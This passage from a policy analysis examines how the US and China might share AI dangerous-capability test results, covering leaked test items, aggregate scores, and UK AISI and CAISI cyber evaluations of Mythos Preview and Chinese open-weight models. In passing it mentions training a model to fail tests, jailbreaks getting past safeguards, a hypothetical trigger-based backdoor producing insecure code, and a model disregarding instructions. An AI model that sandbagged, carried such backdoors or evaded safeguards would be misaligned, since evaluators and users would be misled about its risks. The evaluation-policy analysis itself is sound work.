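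A full set of test items can reveal the threat model by itself. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for biological risks, recommends tasks that match the steps on a path to harm, so that the scores together show whether a model could complete it. This makes a test more informative, but it also lets anyone who has all the tasks, or sometimes just their titles, reconstruct the path.

### What happens when test items leak

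A test item loses much of its value once developers can train on it. Suppose the testing body gives away 20 of its 40 simulated networks, and a later model practises on them. The model now succeeds in 95% of attempts on those 20 and 45% on the others, so its overall score is 70%. Testers who didn't know about the practice would report a 25-point rise in ability that hadn't happened. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that even training material that only resembles the test can inflate a score.

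A leak can also make a dangerous model look safe. A developer who had the items could train the model to fail them, or remove only the knowledge they test, while leaving its other abilities intact. The tester would see a reassuring score and have no obvious reason to doubt it.

The worst outcome is that the model learns something dangerous from the test items. Researchers use the public Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, a set of questions on hazardous knowledge, to check whether they have removed such knowledge from a model. Wallace and colleagues instead used its biology and chemistry questions to help make gpt-oss as capable as possible, so that they could estimate the worst case. They did not release the resulting model.

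It's unclear how much those questions contributed, because most of the improvement came from fewer refusals and better web search. Training on 264 public hacking challenges barely helped. The public evidence so far suggests that a leaked set of test items may damage the test more than it helps the rival's models, although a newer model or better items could change that.

Some researchers want to release far more. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that developers need to know the test items to filter them out of training data, and that outsiders need the same information to investigate suspected contamination. It would let evaluators withhold some items, vet who gets access, or publish after a fixed delay. The argument is good when everyone wants honest scores. Between rivals, it relies on developers discarding material they could benefit from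 keeping, and neither government could easily check that they had.

### Showing part of a test

The easiest compromise is to publish a sample item. Reed and colleagues found no example questions in the three developers' reports. They argue that a single example, with dangerous details removed if necessary, would show readers what a private test measures while preserving many of the benefits of keeping it private. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), another biosecurity test, includes two paired examples publicly and restricts access to the full set of 107 evaluations.

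If the hospital testers released one of their 40 tasks and every later model solved it, the overall score could rise by at most 2.5 points. They could also drop the task from the test and lose almost nothing. Which task they release matters more than how many. An easy task built on an old, repaired flaw would show the format without revealing anything about the two hard stages.

Retired test items can still be dangerous to share, even when they are no longer useful as tests. A hacking task loses most of its danger once everyone has repaired the flaw it uses, but a biology question may help an attacker just as much in ten years. A developer could also learn from retired items how a body writes its tests, and produce hundreds of similar ones for practice. A body should share retired items only when their content has become harmless, not just because models now solve them easily.

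Stand-in tasks use harmless material to test a skill similar to a dangerous one. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes private tests that use either harmful biological agents or "intentional proxies" for them. A simpler stand-in might ask a model to find the mistake in a procedure for growing baker's yeast. A very poor score would be decent evidence that the model lacks basic laboratory knowledge, but a good one wouldn't prove that it could help with anything dangerous. Models can also pass some biological tests by spotting simple statistical patterns, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, so testers have to check that the score doesn't drop sharply when they control for those patterns.

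When sharing with a rival, the explanation of a stand-in task is more sensitive than the task itself. The yeast question gives away nothing, but explaining which dangerous procedure it represents, and why the two are equally difficult, could reveal a great deal. The sharer can leave out the explanation, but the recipient will then have to decide for itself what a good score means.

A government can also describe a method without sharing its content. *BioDisclose* (2026), which tests whether models reveal hazardous biomedical details, has a release policy of this kind. The policy makes public the risk categories, scoring guide, analysis code, overall results, and templates in which placeholders replace sensitive names and quantities. It restricts access to the operational details.

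Even a brief description of a test's format can change how a reader interprets a score. Reed and colleagues cite a virology test on which OpenAI's o1 and its successor o3 both scored 59% when they had to choose one correct answer. When they had to identify every correct answer, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. A foreign official who knew only the first result might think that the newer model was no more capable. Knowing the format would prevent that mistake without the official having to see any virology.

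### Should rivals discuss biological and chemical tests?

In *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, written for Tech Policy Press before the May summit, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) proposed that the United States and China exchange the best ways of red-teaming models for biological and chemical weapons risks. Red-teaming means trying to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses.

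MacCarthy and Schonander point to an evaluation in which the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refused requests about biological weapons less reliably than American models did. Since people anywhere can download Kimi, better testing in China could protect Americans too. They also cite Cold War cooperation on satellite monitoring, on-site inspection and missile data, though they accept that the comparison isn't exact.

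The case against sharing biological test items is that a good one is hard to explain without teaching some biology. To write a difficult question, an expert has to know which step most people fail at, and the marking guide may then include the solution. Bucknall and colleagues had this kind of specialist knowledge in mind. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write about AI techniques, not biology, but two of their points apply here: experts often reveal too much in conversation, and stolen know-how is most useful to someone with the people and equipment to exploit it, as states usually have.

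China has plenty of its own virologists and chemists, which gives supporters a strong reply when the material is textbook science. The reply is weaker for an American judgement about which step stops amateurs, because that judgement could leak from Beijing to people who aren't virologists. The Cold War examples don't settle the matter either, because counting missiles by satellite doesn't reveal how to build them.

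The disagreement is smaller if "ways of testing" excludes the questions and answers. Wallace and colleagues describe how one of their biology tests was made. Scientists with doctorates wrote out laboratory procedures that they had used themselves and that were not available online, then asked what would happen if someone got a step wrong. Twelve other experts took the test to provide a human score for comparison. A Chinese institute could use this description to build its own test with its own scientists, without receiving any American questions. If it already had a similar test, its staff could say so, and American officials would learn something about how seriously China takes the problem.

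A developer could use the same approach to produce training material, so describing it carries some risk. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on similar material, and the model still fell short of human experts at finding errors in procedures. The risk seems small enough to accept for a method that is already public.

General red-teaming advice, such as testing in several languages, can be public. But a specific way around one model's safeguards may also work on another's, so if American testers find one that works on Kimi, they should try it on American models before they tell Beijing. If it works on those too, the American developers need time to fix the weakness first, unless the danger from Kimi is too urgent to wait.

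## Sharing aggregate test results

A government can tell a rival how a model scored while keeping its test items and elicitation methods private. An aggregate result, such as the 45% in the hospital evaluation, summarizes a model's performance over many items without including the items or the model's answers. Nobody can train a model on that figure or use it to attack a hospital. But an analyst may be able to infer more from it than the testers meant to disclose, especially if they later share other figures.

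### What a rival can infer from a score

An analyst in Beijing who sees only the 45% learns little about how capable the model is, because she doesn't know how hard the 40 tasks are. She would learn more if the testing body added that a well-known open-weight model scored 25% on the same tasks. She could then run that model on a Chinese hacking test and see how far ahead of it China's best private model is. If the Chinese model barely beat the open-weight model, the American lead would probably be large.

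If the results are dated, a rival official can estimate how quickly a company is improving, for example by comparing an American model's score with the 20% its predecessor scored eight months earlier. A list of scores also shows which dangers the sharing government tests for, though gaps in the list are hard to interpret. A missing biology score could mean that nobody ran the test, or that the result was alarming.

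High scores show that the test suite is near the limit of what it can measure. If the next model solves 39 of the 40 tasks, the test can't distinguish it from a much better one. Specialists will need months to build harder tasks, and until then the body could miss a big jump in ability.

The analyst can also judge how skilled the testers are. If an American body reports 30% for an open-weight model on a public test, and her colleagues get 50% from the same model on the same test, the Americans are probably worse at elicitation. She would then suspect that their other scores are also too low.

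### UK AISI's reports on a 32-step attack

Two British reports from spring 2026 show how much a careful publication can reveal. They concern Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced on 7 April and released only to selected partners. In the announcement, Anthropic said the model had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The model's technical report, called a system card, briefly described tests that unnamed outside partners ran on simulated networks, or "cyber ranges".

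Later that month, UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gave a fuller account of what were probably the same tests. UK AISI had built a range called The Last Ones, in which a model has to explore a company's network and take it over. UK AISI's follow-up in May, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, added results for a newer version of the model and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

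| Detail | Anthropic's system card | UK AISI, April | UK AISI, May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the attack | Over 10 hours for an expert | 32 steps, about 20 hours for people | 32 steps |
| Success of Mythos Preview | Solved, with no number of attempts | 3 of 10 attempts; 22 steps on average | 6 of 10 attempts, newer version |
| Other models | None had solved it before | Next best, Claude Opus 4.6: 16 steps on average | GPT-5.5: 3 of 10 attempts |
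| Limit on text processed | A limit, with no figure | 100 million tokens | Up to 100 million tokens |
| A separate range with industrial equipment | Not solved | Not solved; stuck on the ordinary IT parts | Solved in 3 of 10 attempts, newer version |

UK AISI did not include the transcripts, its instructions to the model or the commands that worked. It referred readers to a separate paper for more detail on the ranges.

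UK AISI's figures show that Mythos Preview failed to take over the network in seven of ten attempts. Someone who had read only the system card might have assumed that it could succeed whenever it tried. The ten attempts averaged 22 steps, or 220 in total. The three complete attempts account for 96 of those, so the other seven averaged about 18, only slightly more than the 16 that Opus 4.6 averaged. Much of Mythos Preview's lead therefore came from the three complete attempts. UK AISI also published a chart that marks the main milestones of the attack, so a reader can see roughly what a model has achieved after 18 steps. In the May version, according to The Decoder, the ninth and last milestone is full network takeover.

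The result on the industrial range, called Cooling Tower, was more misleading without the British explanation. Anthropic described the model's failure there as a limit on how much its abilities had improved. But the model had got stuck before reaching the industrial equipment, so UK AISI warned that the failure didn't necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking such systems. By May the newer version had completed the range. A Chinese power company relying only on the system card would have underestimated its risk.

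The May report also shows how close UK AISI was to running out of tests. Its standard set of cyber tasks, which is separate from the ranges, included only six that would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a cap of 2.5 million tokens. Without the cap, success rates were so high that UK AISI couldn't calculate time horizons. UK AISI had only two ranges, and the newer version had completed both. It said it was building harder tests with active defences, but until those were ready, a foreign developer could assume the British would struggle to measure the next improvement.

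The same report included estimates of how fast models were improving. In November 2025, UK AISI had estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months, a nearly threefold increase per year. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold per year. The two newest models then exceeded both trends. UK AISI cautioned that its curve was not a forecast, but a foreign ministry deciding how soon to strengthen its networks would still find it useful.

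Readers can misunderstand limitations even when they are published. The ranges had no active defenders, so UK AISI wrote that it could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended systems. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reported this as a finding that the model "can't reliably execute autonomous attacks on hardened networks", which nobody had tested. A specialist news site made this mistake with a clear report in its own language, so a translated summary could easily repeat it. The main limitation therefore belongs in the same sentence as the score.

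UK AISI also didn't control everything that became public about the tests. Anthropic had disclosed that the private ranges contained outdated software, configuration errors and reused credentials, details that aren't in either British report. The American government would have gained little by withholding the Mythos Preview score from China after the UK had published it.

### Measuring how much a result discloses

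To compare ways of reporting a result, suppose there are 16 bands of capability, from 1 (harmless) to 16 (extremely dangerous), and a rival initially thinks a model is equally likely to be in any of them. Information theory measures what the rival learns in bits, where one bit halves the number of possibilities. A report that leaves *n* equally likely bands reveals log₂(16/*n*) bits.

| What the testing body reports | Bands still possible | Bits revealed |
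|---|---|---|
| The exact band | 1 | 4 |
| Which quarter of the scale the model is in | 4 | 2 |
| Whether the model is above band 8 | 8 | 1 |
| That it tested the model to an agreed standard | 16 | Almost 0 |

The last row is "almost" zero because a testing body may choose to test only the models that worry it. If it tests every model in the top eight bands but only a quarter of those in the bottom eight, learning that a model was tested raises the chance that it is in the top half from 50% to 80%. That is a little over a quarter of a bit of information. A body that tests every major model on a fixed schedule doesn't reveal even that much.

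Several pass/fail answers can together reveal an exact result, even though each one seems much safer to share. Suppose the model is in band 11, and the rival asks whether it is above band 8 (yes), above band 12 (no), above band 10 (yes) and above band 11 (no). Only band 11 fits all four answers. The rival could also gather such answers from separate sources, such as a public report, a company's statement about its safeguards and an official's reply to a journalist.

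This works so well because the rival chooses each question after hearing the previous answer. If the two governments fix four thresholds in advance, the answers only place a model in one of five groups, which reveals about 2.3 bits on average instead of 4. Officials can therefore share several pass/fail results fairly safely, as long as they don't let the other side choose the next threshold.

How much a pass/fail answer reveals also depends on the threshold. If the question is whether the model is in band 16, "no" rules out only one band and reveals less than a tenth of a bit, while "yes" reveals all 4 bits. The most alarming answers are often the most informative, and a government may want to withhold them. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that when a model crosses a danger threshold, researchers may choose to publish little more than the overall level of risk.

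If a testing body publishes a full score every month and then publishes only a risk level, other people will guess that something is wrong. They will also guess this if it reports every "no" but publishes nothing when the answer is "yes". A body that expects to withhold detail about bad results should therefore use the less detailed format for good ones too.

The model ignores the uncertainty in real test results, which means that even a precisely reported score rarely identifies a single band. If the 16 bands divide the scale from 0% to 100% equally, the hospital score of 45%, with its 11-point margin, covers parts of four bands and reveals about 2 bits. The model also measures how much someone learns rather than how much harm they could do with it, so it misses that one bit about whether an AI can design a new pathogen matters more than four bits about how well it plays chess.

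### When to share, and in how much detail

A result usually reveals more before a model's release than afterwards. Once people can use a model, a rival may already know that it falls in bands 9 to 12. Learning its exact band then adds only 2 bits of information, and learning that it is above band 8 adds nothing. Before release, a rival's companies could also learn from the same result that a strong competitor is coming. Thurnherr includes leaks to economic competitors among the risks of sharing results early.

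A warning may be of little use if it comes after a model's release. If testers find that the model can break into software that hospitals in both countries use, the hospitals need time to fix that software before the release. The testing body could name the software and recommend an urgent update without giving the model's score or even naming the model.

The line between before and after release can be unclear. Anthropic, for example, announced Mythos Preview but kept most people from using it. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* includes Chinese commentary that called this a high-stakes bet, in which Anthropic disclosed the threat so that people would defend themselves but withheld the ability. Because outsiders can't test such a model themselves, independent results are especially valuable and also reveal the most.

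When the margin of error is already wide, reporting a band instead of an exact score protects less than it seems to, and it can mislead readers. The hospital testers could report that the model scored "between 25% and 50%". Given the margin of error, there is nearly a one in five chance that the model's true success rate on similar networks is above 50%, so they should also say that the model is close to the 50% boundary.

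That caveat can reveal more than the band. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that it was treating Mythos 5 as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons, a level it calls CB-1, but not with novel ones, which it calls CB-2. It said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models, and that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Suppose the CB-2 threshold is just above band 12 of the 16 bands. Reporting "below the threshold" leaves 12 possible bands and reveals about 0.4 bits. Reporting "below the threshold, but close" might leave only bands 11 and 12, which reveals 3 bits in total. Anthropic was right to include the caveat, because a reader who saw only the grade would have underestimated the danger. A government that exchanges similar grades and is honest about the difficult cases can expect to disclose more than the grades themselves.

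Testers also have to decide whether to give one grade for each risk or a single grade for the model. Suppose they assess hacking, biology, chemistry and loss of control. Giving the exact band for all four could reveal up to 16 bits, though usually fewer, because a model that scores high on one risk often scores high on the others. Giving only the band of the worst risk reveals at most 4 bits, but the recipient won't know whether to protect its computer networks or its laboratories. Four pass/fail answers, one for each risk, also reveal at most 4 bits and are much more useful.

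A government can publish a result or give it to the rival in confidence. Confidentiality suits an urgent warning about a weakness that nobody has fixed yet. But if CAISI shared routine results in confidence, American companies might suspect it of privately briefing Beijing on their models. Publishing those results avoids that suspicion and lets outside experts check them.

### The case for telling a rival

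Officials who know nothing about a rival's AI may prepare for the worst, which is band 16 in the 16-band model. Suppose the rival's best AI system is in band 6. If officials learn that it isn't above band 8, the worst case falls from 16 to 8. Learning the exact band would lower it by only another two. A single pass/fail answer, if officials believe it, therefore gives most of the reassurance that the exact band would, while revealing a quarter of the information.

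Washington has reason to want this kind of information. *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (Axios, 2026) describes China's progress towards frontier models as one of the biggest unknowns in AI security and reports that confusion over how to measure the risk was slowing American preparations. Bessent said before the September summit that the US wanted more transparency between the two leading AI powers (Sedensky, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, 2026). In his November speech, he also said the dialogue was meant to prevent misunderstandings, according to The Straits Times.

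The Next Web described unease in China about Anthropic's Mythos model and suspicion on both sides before the September summit. Anthropic's claim about flaws in every major operating system could have led Chinese officials to assume almost anything about the model's abilities. UK AISI reported a narrower finding, that the model could at least attack small, weakly defended business networks once someone had given it access. That is still worrying, but it suggests specific defenses, such as installing security updates and controlling access more strictly.

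Specific results may also get governments to act when general warnings don't. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* argues that shocking events have often led to new technology rules, as when the Chernobyl disaster prompted international reporting of nuclear accidents. A test result could create some of the same urgency without a disaster. It's too early to know whether Mythos has done this, since the U.S. and Chinese governments have agreed to talk but have published little about what they will do.

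### The case against

The reassurance argument holds only when the result is reassuring. If officials learn that the rival's model is above band 8, their worst case is still band 16, and they now know that the danger is real. That could lead them to spend more on defence, which may be sensible, or on catching up.

A score can also help a rival choose targets. If one American company's model scores far above the others, foreign spies know which company to hack. Thurnherr raises a similar concern that risk estimates could give a malicious actor a reason to gain unauthorised access to a model. She also warns that leaked results could draw competitors to research directions they hadn't thought promising. For example, a developer that learns a rival's model suddenly improved at long cyber tasks will look for the cause.

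It's unclear how often disclosing results would intensify a race. The two theoretical models that Guest and Williams compare give different answers, and neither is much help in predicting the effect of a particular score. A country that learns it is far behind might give up on catching the leader or double its budget, while one that learns it is close seems more likely to speed up. Chris McGuire thinks China already believes it can catch up, VOA reported. If he's right, an American score that confirmed this might not change much.

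The clearest risk is to testers' relations with the companies, whose voluntary cooperation CAISI depends on. If one unwelcome disclosure to Beijing led a large developer to withdraw, the US would give up many future results of its own for whatever it learned from one Chinese result.

### How the balance differs for the leader and the follower

Since the US is generally ahead, Chinese officials can use American results to anticipate what their own developers may build in a year or so and prepare defences against the dangers. American officials can use Chinese results to estimate how long the US lead might last, and therefore how much time there is for caution.

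The leading country risks giving the follower a target to aim for, but it may also benefit if the follower takes a newly discovered danger seriously before releasing a similar model. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reports that Bessent doubted there would be discussions with China on AI if China were leading. If he is right, the US has a reason to establish an exchange of results while it is ahead.

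The follower risks looking weak if it does badly, but it also risks being punished if it does well. After the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a model said to rival the best American ones, Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions against developers found to have stolen intellectual property, The Next Web reported. The threat concerned theft, not high scores, but a Chinese official could reasonably expect another impressive result to bring more accusations. Washington might not believe a poor result, because China would have an obvious motive to understate what its models can do, and testers can produce a low score by stopping at their first try.

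Doubts about honesty apply to American results too. If the model is open-weight, the other government can repeat the test and compare scores. If it is closed, that government has to rely on the sharer's word or on a third party such as UK AISI. A low score from a private test of a closed model is therefore weak evidence, but a high score is more believable because the sharer has less reason to invent it.

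For most released models, exchanging per-risk results at thresholds fixed in advance seems worthwhile for both countries. It reveals a limited amount about models that people can already examine, and it helps each government see where to prepare. Sharing exact scores for unreleased models is much harder to justify. If the hospital testers found a serious danger before release, they could give Beijing the warning that hospitals need and withhold the 45% score until the model was public and its developer had agreed to share it.

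## Testing the other country's open-weight models without its help

Washington can find out how well most Chinese models do on a hacking test without asking Beijing, because China's leading developers publish the weights, or trained parameters, of many of their best models for anyone to download. American, British and Japanese government bodies have tested Chinese models. An official preparing for talks should know how much such testing reveals, to avoid trading something away for information that is already available.

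### How the testing works

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the procedure clearly. Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on cloud servers it controlled.

Testers first have to confirm they have the right version. They can compare a checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents, with the one on the download page. They also have to choose how precisely to store each parameter. Using 8 bits instead of 16 halves the memory needed but may make the model perform slightly worse. CAISI used the 8-bit version because Z.ai appeared to serve that version to customers.

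A faulty installation can make a model look weaker than it is. CAISI therefore ran GLM-5.2 with the settings Z.ai recommends and repeated two public tests, one in science and one in mathematics. Its scores matched those Z.ai had published. If GLM-5.2 then did badly on a private test, the installation probably wasn't the cause.

The next step is to choose comparison models, because a score means little on its own. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 61%, and Claude Mythos Preview scored 80%. For its ability tests, CAISI used versions of the American models that lack outer safeguards, such as filters, and aren't available to the public. CAISI therefore needed help from American companies, though not from Z.ai, and a Chinese institute would struggle to make the same comparison.

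Elicitation affects these scores as it does any others. Without an answer format that Z.ai recommends, for example, GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower.

None of this requires the developer's permission beyond the public licence, and downloading a model doesn't export anything to China. The developer learns almost nothing about the tests until the testers publish. If the testers used the company's online service instead, the company could read every question, save it for training, and in principle give a suspected tester a more cautious model. A government with its own copy can run even a secret test on a machine with no internet connection, so the hospital testers could try all 40 of their simulated networks on GLM-5.2 without anyone in China seeing any of them.

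Publication does disclose some details of the tests. Z.ai can now read that CAISI's private test of cyber safeguards has 30 requests and that CAISI tries 30 public jailbreaks on each model. The company still doesn't have the requests, but it knows roughly what kind of attack its next model will face.

### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI's first report in this series, published in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. The difference in safeguards was much bigger. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for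 the American models.

The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced these results as proof that "American AI dominates". A Chinese reader could reasonably wonder whether CAISI had chosen its tests to reach that conclusion. The cost finding deserves some of this suspicion because it depended on a single comparison, in which CAISI found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. When CAISI tested the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, it found that model cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. Both results may be correct, but the first did not show that DeepSeek's models cost more than American ones in general.

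In December 2025, CAISI reported on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, the most capable Chinese model at its release. It solved only 40% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, while GPT-5 solved 73.5%, but it narrowly beat GPT-5 on one mathematics test. CAISI also asked the model politically sensitive questions in four languages. In Chinese, its answers agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, compared with only 7% in English, so a tester who used only English would have missed most of the censorship.

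CAISI's later reports estimate how far Chinese models are behind in months. They use item response theory, a method from school testing that estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together. In CAISI's version, a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the scores, then converts ability to points on a scale where each additional 200 points roughly triples the odds of success. CAISI (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 points, Opus 4.6 999 and GPT-5.5 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, Opus would succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%. DeepSeek performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months older, so CAISI put it eight months behind.

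DeepSeek's own figures suggested a gap of only about two months. CAISI replied that it had committed to its tests in advance and so hadn't cherry-picked ones that made DeepSeek look bad. That is a good answer, though outsiders still can't check the private tests.

In July, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, a model six months older. Its successor, GLM-5.3, came out in August. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). CAISI's parent body, NIST, put the model around four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times (*Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*).

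CAISI published these reports despite the reported pause on its publications, so the pause evidently had exceptions. Other governments still can't count on seeing the next report.

Governments can still test each other's open-weight models themselves, since anyone can download the weights. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that Japan's AI safety institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code. Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. Anthropic competes with the model's developer, Z.ai, and has an interest in the result, but anyone can repeat the experiment.

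### How many months behind?

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. In UK AISI's internal tests of models from January to September 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

The testers gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short cyber tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. They also ran each model ten times on The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack that UK AISI had used to test Mythos Preview. A run cost an estimated $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro at the companies' advertised prices, so cost is unlikely to stop a government from testing a new model.

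The table compares these results with CAISI's and with another index. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the blogger yaroslavvb matches each open model with the first closed model to reach the same score on a general index from the company Artificial Analysis.

| Measure | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, all subjects | About 6 months | About 8 months |
| CAISI, cyber | About 4 months | No figure |
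| UK AISI, short cyber tasks | 4 months | 5 months |
| UK AISI, long simulated attack | Just under 7 months | Over 7 months |
| Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 months | 2.2 months |

The measures disagree on which Chinese model is closer to the frontier. This may be partly because CAISI uses private tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro was one point behind Opus 4.6 on GPQA, a public set of science questions, but 16 points behind on the private PortBench. The Chinese model may have been trained on material from public tests, or the public questions may have become too easy to separate good models from very good ones. Either way, an official who hears that China is "eight months behind" should ask which tests that estimate is based on.

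UK AISI warns against inferring anything about other abilities from its cyber results. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to get their best performance. The gap may also change. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 could match the American models of February 2026, but this doesn't show how soon a Chinese model will match the much stronger ones released that April.

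The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reached correct answers by reproducing computer code from memory after testers had told it not to. Irregular warned that a test recording only success or failure would count those answers as ability.

### What the weights don't show

Testing a downloaded model reveals nothing directly about models that a company hasn't released. A Chinese developer could be running a much better model internally, and American testers would find out only if and when the developer published the weights.

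The hosted service may also behave differently from the weights. A company can add filters to its service that block dangerous questions or politically sensitive answers, but someone who downloads the weights doesn't get those filters. CAISI cautions that its security and safeguards results might have been different if it had tested GLM-5.2 through Z.ai's service. In its safeguards comparison, it also tested American models with their filters and Chinese models without any. That is a fair way to judge what a criminal could do with a downloaded copy, but not how responsibly Z.ai runs its service.

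A model's training history is hard to work out from its behaviour. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai, the model's developer, did not respond to Axios. Two models may give suspiciously similar answers because one trained on the other's outputs, or because both learned from the same websites, some of which are full of text that American models wrote. Only Z.ai has the training records that could settle the question.

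The weights also don't show what the developer did to make the model safe. In *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, says many Chinese developers withhold details of their internal safety tests. Z.ai removed its public list of software flaws that GLM-5.3 had found and said it would publish future findings through state databases.

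Finally, testers see only how a model responds to the inputs they try. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in November that Chinese models might differ in behaviour and security in ways that ordinary evaluations could miss. For example, a developer could train a model to write insecure code only when a request mentions a particular government department, and testers who never mentioned that department would miss the problem.

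Open weights do make it easier to look for such things, because testers can retrain the model, remove its refusals and study its internal calculations. Few companies would let a rival government do that to a closed model. CAISI didn't test GLM-5.2 with its refusals removed, so a determined user could get at least as much from the model as CAISI's results show.

### Open Chinese models and closed American ones

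The best American models are mostly closed, while comparable Chinese models are mostly open, as The Straits Times' *As the US ups the stakes on AI* explains. American officials can therefore study China's best public models in depth, but Chinese officials can study America's best only through the services the companies let them use.

Chinese testers can apply CAISI's procedure to American open-weight models such as gpt-oss, but the results would understate what the best American models can do. In CAISI's December 2025 results, gpt-oss solved 49.5% of the Cybench tasks, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5. The House committee concluded that the US lacks an open-weight model that can compete with Chinese ones on price and performance, so this imbalance seems unlikely to disappear soon.

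The two governments have different reasons to want an exchange. China has more to learn from American test results because it has no other good source of them, which helps explain why Liu Chong wants American companies to disclose risks first. The US can already measure much of what it would otherwise request from China. An American negotiator may see this as a strong position, but a Chinese one could reply that China's developers have been disclosing their models to everyone for years and have received little in return.

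CAISI's reports slightly reduce the imbalance, perhaps unintentionally, because they also give Beijing information about American models. To show how far GLM-5.2 was behind, CAISI published Mythos Preview's score of 57% on ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. A Chinese institute can run the same test on a private Chinese model and estimate how far it is from Mythos Preview.

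### Beijing's proposed export controls

This testing depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish their weights. In July 2026, Reuters reported that Chinese authorities were considering limits on overseas access to the country's most advanced models. Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai had taken part in talks about the limits, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026).

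On 16 October, the commerce and science ministries formally proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of technologies whose export it bans or restricts. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a company would need a licence to export a model's weights if the model passed any of three thresholds: 10²⁶ calculations in training, two trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten on public evaluations. No Chinese model was thought to have passed the training threshold, but four had passed the parameter threshold, including Kimi K3. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* describes the parameter threshold as applying to models trained on "important data", which would narrow it, so the rule's exact reach is uncertain.

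China's draft export controls have large exceptions. The commerce ministry said they would not cover technology that is already open, and that exports for open-source development would get automatic licences once the company had registered them (Global Times, *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*). AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that foreigners could still use Chinese models through online services.

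The registration requirement took effect immediately. On 22 October, an account linked to state television said DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing (*China won't stop its AI from going global*, 2026). The account also said companies could carry on with their commercial plans "as usual" (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*). Public consultation on the draft ran until 15 November (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*).

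So far, Beijing has asked companies to register releases and hasn't visibly stopped one, but advance notice makes it easier to block a later one. ChinaTalk says the top-ten threshold takes account of rankings by foreign organisations. The draft doesn't name any, but a CAISI report that praised a Chinese model might conceivably help bring that model under the controls.

Copies already downloaded would remain available whatever Beijing decided. Kimi K3 shows what American testing of new models might look like without the weights. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, four days before Moonshot AI's deadline for publishing the weights. UK AISI and CAISI could run only a few tests because of how the model was hosted, and they had to estimate its overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone.

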